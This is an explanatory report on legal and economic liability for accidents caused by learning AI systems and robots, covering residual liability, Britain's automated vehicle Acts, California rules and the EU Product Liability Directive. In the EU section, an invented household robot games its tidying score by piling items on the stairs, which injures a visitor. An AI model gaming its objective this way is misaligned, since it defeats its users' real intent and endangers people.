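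For example, suppose the developer's mistake makes the robot knock the worker over, causing a loss of $70,000, and the operator then takes an hour to respond to the alarm, which adds $30,000. The developer alone caused the first $70,000. The other $30,000 needed both failures, so if the two are weighted equally, the developer and operator split it, and the developer owes $85,000 in total and the operator $15,000. If the court thinks ignoring the alarm was twice as bad as the original mistake, the operator pays two-thirds of the $30,000, and the totals become $80,000 and $20,000. This method separates the causal question from the moral one, but the court still has to rely on intuition to decide how much worse one failure was than the other.

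Chockler and Halpern account for knowledge with a separate measure, the *degree of blame*, which is the degree of responsibility that a party should have expected, given what it believed before it acted. Suppose the delivery company never looked at its trip logs and thought there was a 2% chance that its robots' use of the yard would injure someone unless it marked the yard as a no-go area. Its degree of blame is then 0.02. If reading the logs would have raised that estimate to 60%, its degree of blame relative to what it should have known is 0.6.

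Matthias's responsibility gap also appears in this calculation. A developer that assigned zero probability to such an accident has a degree of blame of zero, even if its degree of responsibility is 1. Chockler and Halpern discuss a doctor who doesn't know about a drug's side effects, and they expect a lawyer to argue that the doctor should have known. For learned behaviour in an unspecified context, the hard part of the case is deciding whether the developer should have known such an accident was possible, and the formula can't settle that question.

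People may also want to give a share to the machine. In the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, 36% of participants assigned some fault to the AI system before learning that the law doesn't allow this. In one case, three of them each assigned 10% to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. When they had to remove the AI's share, one gave all of it to the deployer and another raised everyone's share in proportion. The third raised the victim's share to 25% and cut the deployer's to 30%. Under comparative fault, that last change would reduce the victim's recovery on a $100,000 loss by $15,000, although the facts of the accident were the same. In 71 of the 97 divisions that had blamed the AI, at least part of its share moved to the user or the victim instead of the deployer.

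### Care and activity

Economists usually start with the accidents that a liability rule could still prevent. In *Strict Liability Versus Negligence* (1980), Steven Shavell distinguished two decisions that affect the number of accidents. These are the level of care, such as how closely a delivery company monitors each robot, and the level of activity, such as how many trips the robots make.

Under a negligence rule, a company that takes due care pays nothing when an accident happens anyway, so it has no financial reason to count those accidents when it decides how many trips to run. Under strict liability it pays for all of them, so it has a reason both to take care and to cancel trips that aren't worth the risk.

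All negligence rules can still produce the right level of care if courts set the level of due care correctly, a standard result set out in *liability for accidents* (The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics, 2008). To set it correctly, a court generally needs to know how the probability of an accident depends on what each party does. A court can reasonably judge how often somebody should look at a video feed, but it is much less likely to work out how much more training would have kept a robot out of a yard that nobody had thought about.

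### Residual liability

Guerra, Parisi and Pi (2021), in *Liability for robots II*, propose a rule that avoids this second question. If only the operator or only the victim was negligent, that party bears the loss. If both were negligent, the rule can put the loss on either of them or divide it between them. If neither was, the manufacturer pays, even if the robot had no defect. The manufacturer therefore bears the *residual liability*, which is liability for accidents that happen even though everyone whose care the court examines was careful enough.

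The rule suits learned behaviour unusually well. Guerra and colleagues want it to cover "design limitations", cases where a robot meets an unforeseen circumstance and behaves in a way nobody wanted. A court has to decide only whether the operator ignored an alert, skipped maintenance or used the robot somewhere unsuitable, not how much safety research the manufacturer should have done. The manufacturer has a financial reason to keep doing research until another dollar spent would save less than a dollar in expected claims.

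An operator that takes due care still pays nothing for accidents, so it may run too many trips. Guerra and colleagues expect the manufacturer to respond by charging for use. A manufacturer that expects $3,000 a year in liability for a robot making 10,000 trips a year can add 30 cents to the price of each trip. Guerra and colleagues doubt it would work as well to have the operator bear residual liability and press the manufacturer for safer software, because the manufacturer can easily count trips, while a customer would struggle to judge the quality of an algorithm.

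The proposal requires an operator with some control over the robot, even if that means just maintaining it and responding to warnings. Without such an operator, it becomes strict liability for the manufacturer, with a defence if the victim was negligent. It also treats the manufacturer as a single firm and leaves open how the programmer and other suppliers should share liability. No legal system had tried the proposal when Guerra and colleagues published it.

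### A worked example

Suppose a robot has a 1% chance each year of causing an accident that costs a stranger $1,000,000, so the expected loss is $10,000 a year. The operator can spend $2,500 a year on taking care, which lowers the probability by 0.4 percentage points and saves an expected $4,000. The developer can spend $2,000 a year on research, which lowers the probability by 0.3 points and saves an expected $3,000. Both precautions are worth taking.

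| Rule | Who takes precautions | Yearly probability | Expected loss | Cost of precautions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the operator can be liable, and only for negligence | Operator | 0.6% | $6,000 | $2,500 | $8,500 |
| Only the developer can be liable, and strictly | Developer | 0.7% | $7,000 | $2,000 | $9,000 |
| Each always pays half | Neither | 1.0% | $10,000 | $0 | $10,000 |
| Residual liability | Both | 0.3% | $3,000 | $4,500 | $7,500 |

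Under the first rule, the operator takes care because doing so frees it from liability, but the developer gains nothing from research. Under the second, the developer does the research, but the operator has no reason to take care.

The equal split has the worst result, although it sounds fair, because neither the operator nor the developer takes care. The operator's care would cost $2,500 and prevent $4,000 of expected loss, but the operator pays only half of that loss, so it would save only $2,000. The developer would spend $2,000 to save $1,500.

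No other fixed split gets both the operator and the developer to act. Care pays for itself only if the operator bears at least 62.5% of the loss, and research only if the developer bears about 66.7%. These shares add to 129%, more than the whole loss. One solution is for defendants to pay the state instead of the victim, so that their payments need not match the loss. Shavell proposed strict liability of this kind for automated vehicles in 2020. Guerra and colleagues object that victims who receive nothing have little reason to sue.

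Residual liability gets both parties to act by making each bear the whole loss in different circumstances. If the operator skips its care, it pays for any accident. When the developer has done its research, that would cost the operator an expected $7,000 a year, so it spends the $2,500 on care instead. The developer knows it will then pay for any remaining accidents. Without research, these would cost it $6,000 a year. With research, it pays $2,000 plus $3,000, which is $1,000 less.

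Under comparative fault, unlike a fixed split, the shares depend on what the parties did. If a court could judge the developer's research as reliably as the operator's care, it could make whichever was negligent pay, and both would take precautions. The total would again be $7,500. But the victim would bear the remaining $3,000 of expected loss, and the court would need knowledge about research that it probably lacks.

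### When the assumptions fail

The example assumes that the effects of the two precautions add up, but Guerra and colleagues expect better robots to make human care less useful. If the two precautions together cut the probability by only 0.5 points, taking both costs $9,500 in total, and the operator's care alone is the better choice at $8,500. Residual liability still gives the right result, because the developer won't spend $2,000 on research to save $1,000.

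Precautions can also depend on each other, like an alarm and a person listening for it. Suppose each alone cuts the probability by 0.1 points and both together cut it by 0.7. Neither is worth paying for alone, so the rules that place liability on a single party all leave the cost at $10,000. Residual liability can lower it to $7,500, but only if the court requires the operator to listen as carefully as would make sense if there were a working alarm. If the court excuses the operator because there was no alarm, the developer has no reason to install one.

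The example also leaves out bargaining. A strictly liable developer could offer the operator $3,000 off the price in return for taking care. The operator would be $500 better off and the developer $1,000, and the total cost would fall from $9,000 to $7,500. Two firms that must split the loss equally could likewise agree that both will act. Bargaining helps least when only a negligent operator is liable, because the remaining loss then falls on a stranger, who can't pay the developer in advance to do research. Legal rules therefore matter more when the victim is a passer-by than when the loss falls on companies that have a contract with each other.

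Residual liability also works only if a court can tell whether the operator took care. If it can't, the operator can save its $2,500 and leave the developer to pay, and the total cost rises to $9,000. But once the developer has done its research, care is worthwhile for the operator as long as a court would detect a lapse in at least 36% of accidents. Guerra and colleagues expect manufacturers to install logs and cameras, since proof of the operator's negligence would save them money.

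Finally, everyone must be able to pay what they owe. An operator with only $200,000 to lose would save $2,500 by skipping care and risk an expected loss of only $1,400.

### When the AI gets better

Care that is worth its cost today may not be next year. De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, study how this affects whether to hold the developer or the operator liable. In their model, a professional such as a doctor asks an AI system whether to go ahead with a risky treatment. She can pay to check the answer, although the check catches only some errors. The developer can spend money to make the system more accurate, but customers can't see whether it has.

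If the doctor is liable, she checks the system's advice when checking is worth the effort. But the developer spends nothing on accuracy, because it can't charge more for an improvement that customers can't see. If the developer is liable, it invests in accuracy, but the doctor may follow the advice too readily because the developer will pay for any harm. She may also turn down a treatment that is worth the risk, because she knows she won't check the advice and fears for her reputation.

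The best rule therefore depends on how accurate the system already is. With the values in the paper's numerical illustration, its formulas imply that a liable doctor checks a favourable answer if the system is reliable between roughly 14% and 89% of the time. Below that range she chooses the safe treatment, and above it she goes ahead without checking. Making her liable is useful only if it gets her to check, and holding the developer liable becomes the better choice somewhat before accuracy reaches the top of the range. If customers could observe accuracy, making the doctor liable would also produce the right investment, because customers would pay for a better system. Reliable public testing could therefore provide some of the incentives that liability otherwise would.

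De Chiara and colleagues also consider a rule close to residual liability, under which the doctor is liable unless she checked, and the developer is liable if she did. This rule leads to too much checking, some of it done only to shift the liability. If the system is very accurate, the doctor stops checking and accepts the risk of being sued, so the developer has no reason to invest.

This is a problem for residual liability if courts settle on a fixed list of things an operator must do. Guerra and colleagues avoid it by assuming that courts set due care correctly, and the correct level falls as robots improve. In the worked example, if the operator's care cut the probability of an accident by only 0.2 percentage points after an update, the operator would spend $2,500 to prevent $2,000 of expected loss. A court that still required this care would waste $500 a year per robot.

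### Developers further up the chain

Many firms that deploy AI rent a model from someone else. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one provider that sells access to several competing firms, such as travel agencies with customer service chatbots. Only these firms bear the cost when a chatbot gives harmful advice. Competition generally leads the firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits. The provider may invest too little, because the fees it negotiates don't give it the full value of its safety work.

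Tsoy finds similar results if the provider is liable for accidents, which makes sense because the parties in the model negotiate the fees. A minimum safety standard raises investment, but a strict one may slow adoption or drive the provider out of the market. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) presents a model in which a weak standard can make matters worse. Tsoy doesn't find this effect, and attributes the difference to the earlier model's simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining.

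Tsoy models everyday errors rather than catastrophes and assumes that more safety data reduces accidents at a steady rate. That assumption seems reasonable for rude or unqualified answers, which a provider can collect and train against, but much less convincing for accidents in contexts where nobody has thought to collect data.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the same economic reasoning to the many firms behind an AI agent. If several parties can each reduce the risk, a rule under which one of them bears none of the loss gives that party a reason to spend too little on prevention. The paper argues that, at present, the person who approves an agent's final step may be liable while the designer of the memory component that caused the error is not. Residual liability as Guerra and colleagues describe it wouldn't fix this by itself, since the designer may be a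 separate supplier that pays only if its contract with the manufacturer requires it to.

All of these rules depend on what evidence survives the accident. Chan (2026), in *Optimal Medical Liability for AI*, studies AI systems that act as doctors, where a patient may get worse because the AI made a mistake, she didn't follow its instructions or the disease progressed. If the medical record can separate these causes, making the AI's side pay for its own errors works well. If it can't, a payment large enough to deter the AI's errors also protects patients who ignore their instructions, and the best rule could be anything from no liability to strict liability. For harms with joint causes, Chan recommends scoring each party's marginal responsibility instead of deciding which cause was the real one.

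Chan also points out that developers can design the record on which their future liability depends, so the black boxes that Guerra and colleagues hope for are less reassuring. A developer with residual liability has a strong reason to record every alert the operator ignored, but much less reason to record how uncertain its own model was.

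## Britain's automated vehicle laws: one firm named in advance and an insurer that pays first

Britain has decided in advance who pays when a self-driving car hurts somebody, whereas the jury in *Benavides* divided the fault more than six years after the crash. Under Part 1 of the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the car's insurer compensates the victim and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 deals mainly with safety and criminal law. It makes one company responsible to the government for how a car drives itself, and it protects the person in the driving seat from prosecution for most of what the car does.

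The insurance rules have been in force since April 2021, but much of the 2024 Act still depended on regulations that had not been made by late 2026. The crash described here is therefore set a few years from now, when both Acts are fully in operation.

### A crash in roadworks

Suppose a contractor closes two lanes of an English motorway overnight and sends the traffic through a gap in the central reservation. The cones follow an unusual curve, and the crew has only half removed the old white lines. A car that is driving itself while its owner reads in the driving seat follows the old lines between two cones and hits a road worker, whose injuries cost him £200,000. Nobody had tested the car on a layout like this, and during training it had learned to rely on painted lines when they conflicted with cones.

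The worker claims against the car's insurer. He has to prove his losses and show that the car was driving itself and caused at least part of the accident. A car is "driving itself" if nobody is controlling it or needs to monitor it. He doesn't have to show that the car was defective, that anyone was careless or that anyone could have foreseen the mistake. He can still sue the developer, but he has little reason to.

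If he had stepped outside the safety barrier without looking, a court might hold him 20% responsible, and the insurer would owe £160,000. For this calculation, the 2018 Act treats the car's behaviour as if it were the insurer's fault. The court has to weigh his carelessness against the car's behaviour, and the Act gives no method for doing so.

The owner can claim for her own injuries too, unless the accident was wholly due to her negligence in letting the car start driving itself when it wasn't appropriate. Browne Jacobson's *Automated vehicle insurance and the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* explains that she still receives a reduced sum if she was only partly to blame.

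### Altered software and missed updates

Insurers can't use the policy's terms to avoid this liability, with one exception. The policy may exclude or limit the owner's own claim if the accident resulted directly from software changes that the policy prohibits, made by her or with her knowledge. The same applies if she failed to install an update that she knew, or ought to have known, was safety-critical, meaning that the car was unsafe to use without it.

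Her mistake doesn't reduce the worker's compensation. The insurer pays him and can then recover the money from her, to the extent the policy allows. Someone insured on the car who doesn't hold the policy, such as her husband, has slightly more protection, because prohibited changes count against him only if he knew the policy prohibited them.

The rule on updates could be harsh on owners. Developers correct learned behaviour mostly by retraining a model and sending out a new version. If the developer had already sent out an update to fix the problem with old lane markings, and the owner had put it off for a month, she could owe her insurer £160,000. Much would depend on how clearly the car's notice explained what the update was for.

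### The company, the operator and the person in the seat

Under the 2024 Act, the government authorises a car as self-driving only if it passes the *self-driving test*. The car must be able to travel safely and legally while nobody controls it or watches the road ready to step in immediately. The authorisation also specifies where and in what circumstances the car passes, which gives its operational design domain legal force.

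Each authorised car has an *authorised self-driving entity*, a company generally responsible for ensuring that the car continues to pass the test. The law firm Shoosmiths' guide, *Automated Vehicles Act*, gives the manufacturer as an example. The company must be reputable, financially sound and competent, and a public register lists its name. The government knows which company to approach even if a supplier trained the driving software.

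A *licensed no-user-in-charge operator* oversees journeys on which nobody in the vehicle needs to be ready to drive, such as robotaxi trips. It has general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems during the journey.

The *user-in-charge* is someone in the car who could take control but isn't controlling it while the self-driving feature is on. In the roadworks crash, the owner is the user-in-charge. A user-in-charge commits no offence through the way the car drives, so prosecutors couldn't charge the owner with careless or dangerous driving, even if she could have looked up and grabbed the wheel. Neither Vasquez nor McGee would have had this immunity, because both were supposed to be watching the road.

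In most other respects the law still treats her as the driver. The immunity doesn't cover her own condition or qualifications, so she can't be drunk or unlicensed. She also commits a new offence if she turns the feature on when it would be obvious to a careful user that the car's condition makes this dangerous, for example because mud covers its sensors. If somebody dies as a result, the maximum sentence is life imprisonment.

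### Taking back control

A *transition demand* is a signal from the car that the user-in-charge must take control within a set period. The government must set rules designed to ensure that users, including those with disabilities, can perceive the signal and have enough time to prepare and take over. The car must keep driving safely in the meantime. If the user doesn't respond, the car must alert her again when the period ends and deal safely with the situation.

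| What happens at the roadworks | Can prosecutors charge the owner over the driving? |
|---|---|
| The car makes no demand and hits the worker | No |
| The car makes a demand but hits the worker before the period ends | No |
| She takes over, but the car has left her heading straight for the worker | Only if her own driving after that falls below the standard of a careful and competent driver and contributes to the crash |
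| She ignores the demand, and the car hits the worker after the period ends | Usually, but not if the crash resulted from the car's failure to deal safely with her lack of response |
| She had deliberately tampered with the car to use the feature outside its authorised area | Yes |

To rely on the immunity, she normally has to prove that she was the user-in-charge and that the period hadn't ended. But if she argues that the car failed to cope with her lack of response, she needs only enough evidence to raise the issue, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. In practice she will need the car's records, which may be held by a company with an interest in blaming her.

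The Act doesn't specify how many seconds a user should have to take over. Someone absorbed in a novel may need several to work out what the cones mean, and research on automation complacency suggests that regulators shouldn't assume a quick response. But a longer period would not have saved the road worker. A car can prompt the user to take over only if it detects a problem, and this one had no indication that it was on the wrong side of the cones.

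### What the government can do to the company

The government can penalise the authorised entity if the car commits a *traffic infraction*, which generally means doing something that would have been an offence if a person had been in control. When applying this test, officials must assume that nothing can be proved about the imaginary driver's state of mind, so nobody has to look for an equivalent of intention or knowledge inside a neural network.

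Officials can fine the authorised entity, make it compensate road users or order it to take steps against similar infractions. They can also suspend the car's authorisation, even while they are still investigating a suspicion. An authorisation can cover every car of one type, so a suspension can stop the same learned mistake across the whole fleet. If the car had been a robotaxi, officials couldn't penalise the authorised entity for an infraction caused wholly by the operator's breach of the licensing rules, but they could if both companies had contributed to it.

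An infraction doesn't by itself make the company guilty of a crime. The main offences concern safety information. If engineers had seen the car follow old lines on a test track, for example, the company could be prosecuted for leaving this out of a report it had to give the government. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or 14 if the missing information would have revealed an increased risk of the kind of incident that then killed or seriously injured someone. The company can defend itself against the basic offence by proving that it took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence.

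The government can also require the company to nominate an individual responsible for this information. If the company commits the basic offence, that person is guilty too unless they prove their own diligence. Any senior manager who consented to the offence or connived in it is also guilty. This only partly solves the problem of vague safety duties seen at Uber, because a company that never looked for a weakness may have nothing to conceal.

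Separate government inspectors investigate what caused a crash. They can demand information and, normally with a warrant, search premises. Like the NTSB, they look for ways to reduce risk and do not determine blame or liability.

### Who bears the final cost

Once a judgment or an enforceable agreement has fixed the insurer's payment, anyone else who was liable to the worker has the same liability to the insurer. If the insurer recovers more than it paid, the difference goes to the worker. But the Act doesn't make the developer liable for anything new. The insurer's claim rests on existing common law and product liability law, as HSF Kramer's *Green light for new Automated and Electric Vehicles Act* (2018) points out. The insurer therefore has to prove that somebody was negligent or that the car was defective, which the worker did not have to do.

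If the insurer proves that the contractor carelessly left the old lines visible, it can apparently recover the whole £160,000 from the contractor. The contractor can then seek a contribution from the developer if the developer was also liable. If the insurer can't prove a case against anyone, it bears the loss and spreads it over its customers' premiums.

Foreseeability matters again at this stage, at least in a negligence claim, because the developer can argue that nobody could have expected the car to misread this layout. But the dispute is now between two companies, and the worker has already been able to claim his money. An insurer also sees many crashes, so it may notice a pattern that one victim would miss.

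The insurer still needs evidence about the model. The 2024 Act allows regulations requiring the authorised entity to share information with insurers. However, a general power to disclose doesn't normally cover information that could harm someone's commercial interests, unless the regulations provide for this or the person disclosing it reasonably considers it necessary. Shoosmiths calls the Act "light on detail" and expects that several sets of regulations will be needed to clarify how liability is allocated. The EU's new rules on defective products address similar problems of proof.

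This matters for safety as well as fairness. Guerra and colleagues would put residual liability on the manufacturer. In Britain the insurer bears it, and the developer loses money mainly if claims against it succeed or if high premiums put buyers off its cars. Suppose 100,000 cars of one model cause ten crashes like this a year. The total cost is £1.6 million, or £16 a car, which is too little to change many buyers' choices. Even that small effect assumes that insurers can price the risk of learned behaviour accurately.

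### As safe as a careful and competent driver

The government judges a car's safety using a *statement of safety principles*, which must aim to make authorised cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This is a higher standard than matching the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or texting.

It is less clear how to make the comparison. Suppose careful drivers injure ten people per 100 million miles, one of them in roadworks, while a self-driving model injures six, three of them in roadworks. The model injures 40% fewer people overall but three times as many in roadworks. Under the Act, it could be judged to pass or fail. Because the test depends on location and circumstances, the government could authorise the model everywhere except in roadworks, but the car would then have to recognise roadworks reliably, which it failed to do.

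The same standard could make it harder to decide whether there was an infraction. If a dozen human drivers had followed the old lines that night, it would be hard to say that a careful driver would have done better. The insurer would have to pay the worker whether or not there was an infraction.

In its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), the industry body ITS UK supports the government's draft principles, which cover areas including hazards, road conditions and vulnerable road users. The London Assembly Transport Committee is more sceptical in *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026). Operators base their safety claims on studies in US cities, and the committee was unconvinced that the results would hold on London's complicated roads.

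### How much was in force in late 2026

| Date | What takes effect |
|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | The insurer's liability under the 2018 Act |
| 20 May 2024 | General provisions of the 2024 Act |
| 1 January 2026 | Offences of tampering with vehicles and fitting unsuitable parts extend to software |
| 15 May 2026 | Most of the permit scheme for automated taxi and bus services |
| 7 January 2027 | Restrictions on marketing terms such as "self-driving" and "driverless" |

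The dates come from the Acts and their official notes, Digital Policy Alert's *Sections 55 and 56 of Automated Vehicles Act entered into force*, and Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime* (2026).

The government can't authorise any car under the 2024 Act until both Houses of Parliament approve the safety principles, which were out for consultation until 9 September 2026. Without an authorised car, nobody can be a user-in-charge or have the immunity that comes with that role. The encyclopedia article *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* reports that in 2025 the government postponed the Act's full operation from 2026 to late 2027.

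The 2018 Act is in force, but it covers only cars the government has listed as able to drive themselves safely. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, recommended applying the Act's liability rules to any car authorised as self-driving. In May 2026, ministers opened applications for a pilot of driverless passenger services, but the London Assembly committee reported in October that nobody had yet launched one in Europe.

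### California's notices to manufacturers

California also names a company in advance, but for traffic violations instead of compensation. Police there used to be unable to ticket a driverless car because a traffic citation required a driver. Since 1 July 2026, an officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law can issue a *notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance* to the manufacturer. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires the manufacturer to send the notice to the department within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it for priority review because the car seemed dangerous.

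The notice carries no fine, according to the car website Wheelfront. Under *Vehicle Code section 38752*, as published by Public.Law, it also creates no presumption that the car is unsafe, and the manufacturer can contest it. The notice is mainly useful for informing a department that can shrink a company's fleet, restrict where it drives or suspend the company's permit.

The department used its powers in November 2026 in a case very like the invented crash. It barred Waymo's robotaxis from the state's freeways after they drove through construction zones, CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports. Kelety (2026), in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, quotes the department's description of the cars as an "imminent hazard". Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* describes a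 Waymo recall over similar behaviour. In some incidents, the software had prioritised avoiding other hazards, and in others it had failed to recognise the construction zone properly.

California's rules allow an immediate restriction in such cases, which the department lifts once the manufacturer convinces it that the problem is fixed. Manufacturers must also keep, for three years, sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision. That data would show what the car detected among the cones, but not why its training led it to follow the lines.

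The notice and the freeway ban do not compensate an injured road worker. A manufacturer must prove that it has insurance or other funds to meet a court judgment, but the worker would still have to win a claim or reach a settlement. Under the British scheme, the insurer would owe him compensation without proof that anyone was at fault.

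## The EU's Product Liability Directive: makers pay for products that go on learning

In Britain, an insurer that has paid the victim of a self-driving car must still prove negligence or a defect to recover the money. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, makes that kind of proof easier and covers almost every product. It requires manufacturers to compensate people injured by a defective product, even if nobody was careless. The directive replaces one from 1985 and deals expressly with products that learn.

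The directive applies to products that a company first supplies or uses commercially in the EU after 8 December 2026. The original text had "after 9 December 2026", which left products supplied on 9 December outside both the old rules and the new ones. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) closed this gap by making the date one day earlier.

### A robot that tidies things onto the stairs

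Suppose a company sells a household robot that picks things up off the floor. It keeps learning in each home, and its score rises with the area it clears and falls with the time it takes. The company can send it new software over the internet. Over three months in one house, the robot learns that the quickest way to clear the hall is to put everything on the stairs, which its sensors don't register as floor. One evening a visitor treads on a toy lorry on the third step and breaks her hip.

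Nobody taught the robot this habit, which it developed after leaving the factory. To get compensation from the company, the visitor must prove that the robot was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it.

### Software counts, information does not

The new directive treats software as a product, which lawyers used to dispute, and its developer as a manufacturer. This includes AI systems that customers reach only through the cloud. The developer of the phone app that sent a courier through the supermarket's service yard could therefore be strictly liable in France, though probably not in England.

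Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a robot it sells is still liable for the software's defects.

Information is not a product either, which makes chatbots a difficult case. Izquierdo Grau (2026), in *Manufacturer's liability for continuous product learning*, imagines someone with a fever asking a chatbot on a phone for medical advice, and concludes that the phone's manufacturer would not be liable for the answer. The chatbot's developer has a weaker defence. A court could treat the bad advice as information, like an error in a medical book, but it could also treat a model that keeps producing such advice as defective software.

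### Defects that appear after the sale

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A warning in the manual doesn't make an unsafe product safe. The court must consider all the circumstances, including "any ability to continue to learn or acquire new features" after the sale.

Recital 32, in the directive's introduction, explains the purpose of this. A company that designs a product that can start behaving in unexpected ways should still answer for any harm that follows. Recitals guide judges but are not binding. The visitor still has a good case, because people are entitled to expect that a tidying robot won't leave toys on the stairs, and she can show that it did without explaining how it learned to.

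Izquierdo Grau would consider continued learning only for systems that change after the sale. He calls these systems "generative", which is confusing because many generative models have fixed weights once they are on sale. A robot with fixed weights can also be defective, but its maker can't claim that the fault developed later.

Normally, a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after it supplied the product. The robot company can't do so here, because the exemption doesn't apply if the defect comes from software within the manufacturer's control, a missing safety update or a substantial modification that it made or authorised. A manufacturer keeps control of a product for as long as it can send software updates, and the directive's recitals mention machine-learning algorithms.

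A company might respond by selling robots that learn but have no internet connection, so that its control ends with the sale. This probably wouldn't help much. The visitor could argue that the robot was defective when it was sold, because it could already learn dangerous habits and had nothing to stop it.

Suppose the company had sent out an update to correct the habit and the owner hadn't installed it. According to the recitals, a manufacturer isn't liable for a missing security update if the owner failed to install the one it supplied. The company would probably argue that the same applies here, and the visitor would reply that the habit came from the company's earlier software.

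### Proving a defect in a learned system

The visitor doesn't have the robot's training records. If she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, such as photographs of the stairs and the owner's account of the robot's habits, the court must order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. It can also require the company to present the evidence in an understandable form, which matters when the raw material is three months of sensor logs.

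Sometimes the court must presume part of her case, although the company can always try to prove the opposite.

| Situation | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The company fails to disclose relevant evidence as ordered | A defect |
| The robot breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury | A defect |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the injury | A defect |
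| The robot is defective, and the injury is of a kind that typically results from that defect | That the defect caused the injury |
| Proof is excessively difficult even after disclosure, but she shows that a defect or a causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The recitals give an exploding glass bottle as an example of an obvious malfunction. The robot is a less clear case, since it was doing what its training rewarded. The last row of the table will probably help her most, because the recitals give machine learning as an example of technology that can make proof too difficult. She doesn't have to explain how the AI works or why that makes her case hard to prove.

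The claimant must still show that a defect is likely, and the directive doesn't set a probability for "likely". This standard will help claimants most in countries whose courts normally demand a high degree of certainty.

### Which losses the company must cover

Only people can claim under the directive, although an insurer that has paid an injured person can take over her claim. The table assumes that the visitor was carrying a laptop and that the robot fell down the stairs with her.

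| Loss | Amount | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Medical costs and lost earnings | €63,000 | Yes |
| Pain and suffering | €15,000 | Yes, if national law compensates it |
| Laptop, used for work and at home | €1,500 | Yes; only property used solely for work is excluded |
| Recovering family photographs from it | €500 | Yes |
| Recovering clients' files from it | €3,000 | No; these are professional data |
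| The robot | €2,000 | No; the defective product itself is excluded |
| A client's lost profit after she misses a deadline | €10,000 | No; this is purely financial loss |

She can therefore recover up to €80,000. Privacy violations and discrimination don't support a claim by themselves, so the directive wouldn't help a job applicant whom a hiring system had learned to reject because of her sex. Victims of these harms have to rely on other laws.

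If another firm supplied a defective navigation program for the robot, that firm is liable too, and the visitor can collect the whole €80,000 from either company. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, she can also claim from the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. A shop is liable only if nobody can identify a responsible company in the EU and the shop fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of her request. None of these companies can use a contract to limit what it owes her.

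The company that pays can seek recourse from the other under national law, but the directive contains no method for calculating their shares. It does let the robot's manufacturer agree not to seek recourse against a small software firm. The manufacturer then bears the whole loss, even if the firm's program was the robot's only defect.

Carelessness by a third party doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes. If the robot's owner had noticed toys on the stairs all week and done nothing, the visitor could still recover €80,000 from the manufacturer. The visitor's own carelessness can reduce her compensation. If a court held her 20% responsible for running downstairs in the dark, she would get €64,000.

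Under this EU rule, a manufacturer in Tesla's position in *Benavides* would owe the victims compensation for the whole loss, rather than only the 33% share that Tesla owed.

The visitor has three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. Claims normally expire ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 if an injury is slow to emerge. Izquierdo Grau thinks the ten-year limit is unsuitable for a product whose features keep changing. Under the recitals, learning that substantially modifies a product starts a new ten-year period, which partly addresses this problem. But it may be hard to say when a habit that formed over three months became a substantial modification.

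### When an operator becomes a manufacturer

Suppose a home-care company buys 200 of these robots and places them with its clients. Operating the robots doesn't in itself make the company liable under the directive, which is aimed at companies that make and supply products. A client who trips over something on her stairs can sue the robot's manufacturer under the directive. To sue the care company, she normally has to use national law and prove fault, for example by showing that its staff had seen the cluttered stairs and ignored them. The directive leaves these national rights intact.

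The care company's position changes if it *substantially modifies* the robots and then puts them back into service. Product safety law may define what counts as substantial. If it doesn't, the change must alter the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's original risk assessment did not foresee, and must also create or increase a danger.

Retraining the tidying robots to help people out of chairs would almost certainly qualify. If the care company did this without the manufacturer's consent, it would become liable as a manufacturer, and nobody would have to prove it was at fault. It could escape liability by proving that the defect was unrelated to the modification, for example if a retrained robot left toys on the stairs just as it did before. If the manufacturer had authorised the retraining, it would remain liable for the result.

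A firm that develops a robot for its own use is a manufacturer from the start, so a delivery company that trained its own fleet couldn't avoid the directive by calling itself an operator.

Changes that don't amount to a substantial modification may leave a gap. The care company might adjust the robots' settings without the manufacturer's consent and make them dangerous. The manufacturer could then argue that the defect arose later and outside its control, while the care company would not count as a manufacturer. The client would have to prove fault under national law.

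An operator that merely uses a learning robot probably doesn't modify it, even though its clients' homes influence what the robot learns, because the manufacturer designed the robot to learn from its surroundings.

### Could anyone have discovered the defect?

The company escapes liability for the robot's defect if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover it. This is the *development risk defence*. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible anywhere, not what the company's own engineers knew.

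*The Development Risks Defence in the Digital Age* (Izquierdo Grau, 2024) traces the defence to the debate that followed thalidomide, a drug first sold in West Germany in 1957. Doctors prescribed it for nausea in pregnancy, and about 4,000 babies were born with malformations. European governments disagreed about whether manufacturers should pay for dangers that science could not yet detect. As a compromise, the 1985 directive included the defence but allowed each state to exclude it.

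Under the new directive, the relevant period continues after the sale for as long as the product remains within the manufacturer's control. A company that can update its robots therefore has to keep up with new knowledge. If owners in other cities had already complained about cluttered stairs, the defence would probably fail against the visitor.

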